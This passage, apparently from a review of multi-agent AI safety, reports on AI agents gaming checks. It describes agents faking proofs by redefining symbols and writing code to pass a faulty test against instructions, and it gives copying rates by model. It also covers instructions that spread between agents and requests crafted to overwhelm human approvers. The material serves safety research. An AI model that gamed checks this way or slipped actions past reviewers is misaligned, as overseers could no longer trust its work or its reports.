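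Malicious instructions that spread are also hard to classify. The first message fits under malicious communications. If it persuades the receiver to pass it on, however, the next copy comes from an honest agent through a genuine channel. Suppose an attacker persuades $k$ agents directly, and every persuaded agent goes on to persuade $R$ others on average. For $R$ below 1, the expected total is at most

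$$k(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{k}{1-R}$$

With $k = 1$, this gives 2 agents for $R = 0.5$ and 10 for $R = 0.9$. If $R$ is above 1, the instruction may reach most of the network. A limit on the attacker's own messages is therefore useful only alongside a limit on $R$, which depends on how the honest agents behave.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, list 193 threats in nine categories. Some, such as injection and trust exploitation, overlap with the five vectors. Others concern features the hospital model lacks, including persistent memory, access to software tools and proof of an agent's identity. Several threats target the people who approve the agents' actions. For example, a request to "schedule follow-up emails" may conceal five operations, one of which reads 50,000 customer records. A workflow with five agents may generate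 so many approval requests that a tired reviewer accepts them all.

Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidate threats, and a certified specialist carried out the first review, so the final count of 193 does not measure how common these threats are. They then scored 16 security frameworks against the final list. They report that no framework covers a majority of any category, yet they give the best one 65.3% coverage. These two findings are compatible if 65.3% is an average score of 1.96 divided by the maximum of 3, but then a framework that covered nothing would still score 1, or 33%.

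### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Unwanted behaviour can also spread without an attacker. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote computer-checked mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in its statement. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems this way.

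The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes exploits that spread among agents through a message board. The foundation points out that the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so incidents like this do not show how much the agents influenced one another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, investigated this influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (an agent was counted again in each round it worked). Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test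 pass by writing code to fit it.

In the most direct comparison, Vaid gave agents a record of their teammates' work and varied how many accepted cheats it contained:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The increase cannot come from dishonest agents seeking out other dishonest agents, because Vaid controlled the record. But the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

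Agents copy a cheat partly because it was approved. When the record also showed that the cheat had later failed an audit, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. But agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest, leaving 191 free to choose. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. On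 the second problem, none of the agents that were free to choose cheated.

The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of a cheating neighbour. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, so most of the 11% who cheated in the first of those rounds had not seen a cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason they cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record. The experiments with planted records are therefore better evidence of influence than the networks.

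These experiments do not test a bound from multi-agent reinforcement learning. The models had fixed weights and did not learn from reward. Each agent worked on its own copy of a problem, so the group had no joint return to protect. The planted cheater did not search for the most harmful message, so the results do not describe a worst case.

Such a test could use the defence that votes over small sets of messages. With six neighbours and sets of two, 10 of the 15 possible sets are honest if one neighbour cheats, but only 6 are if two do, so the guarantee would tolerate only one cheating neighbour. Vaid's agents did not use this defence, since they read all six submissions together. Even if they had, the guarantee would ensure only that some honest set supported the chosen action. That would not rule out cheating, because honest failures alone led some agents to cheat.

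The networks do cast doubt on that guarantee's assumption that the number of false messages stays within a preset limit. Agents that began honestly later submitted cheats for their neighbours to read, so an operator would have to set the limit for the end of the run, when there may be many more cheaters than at the start.
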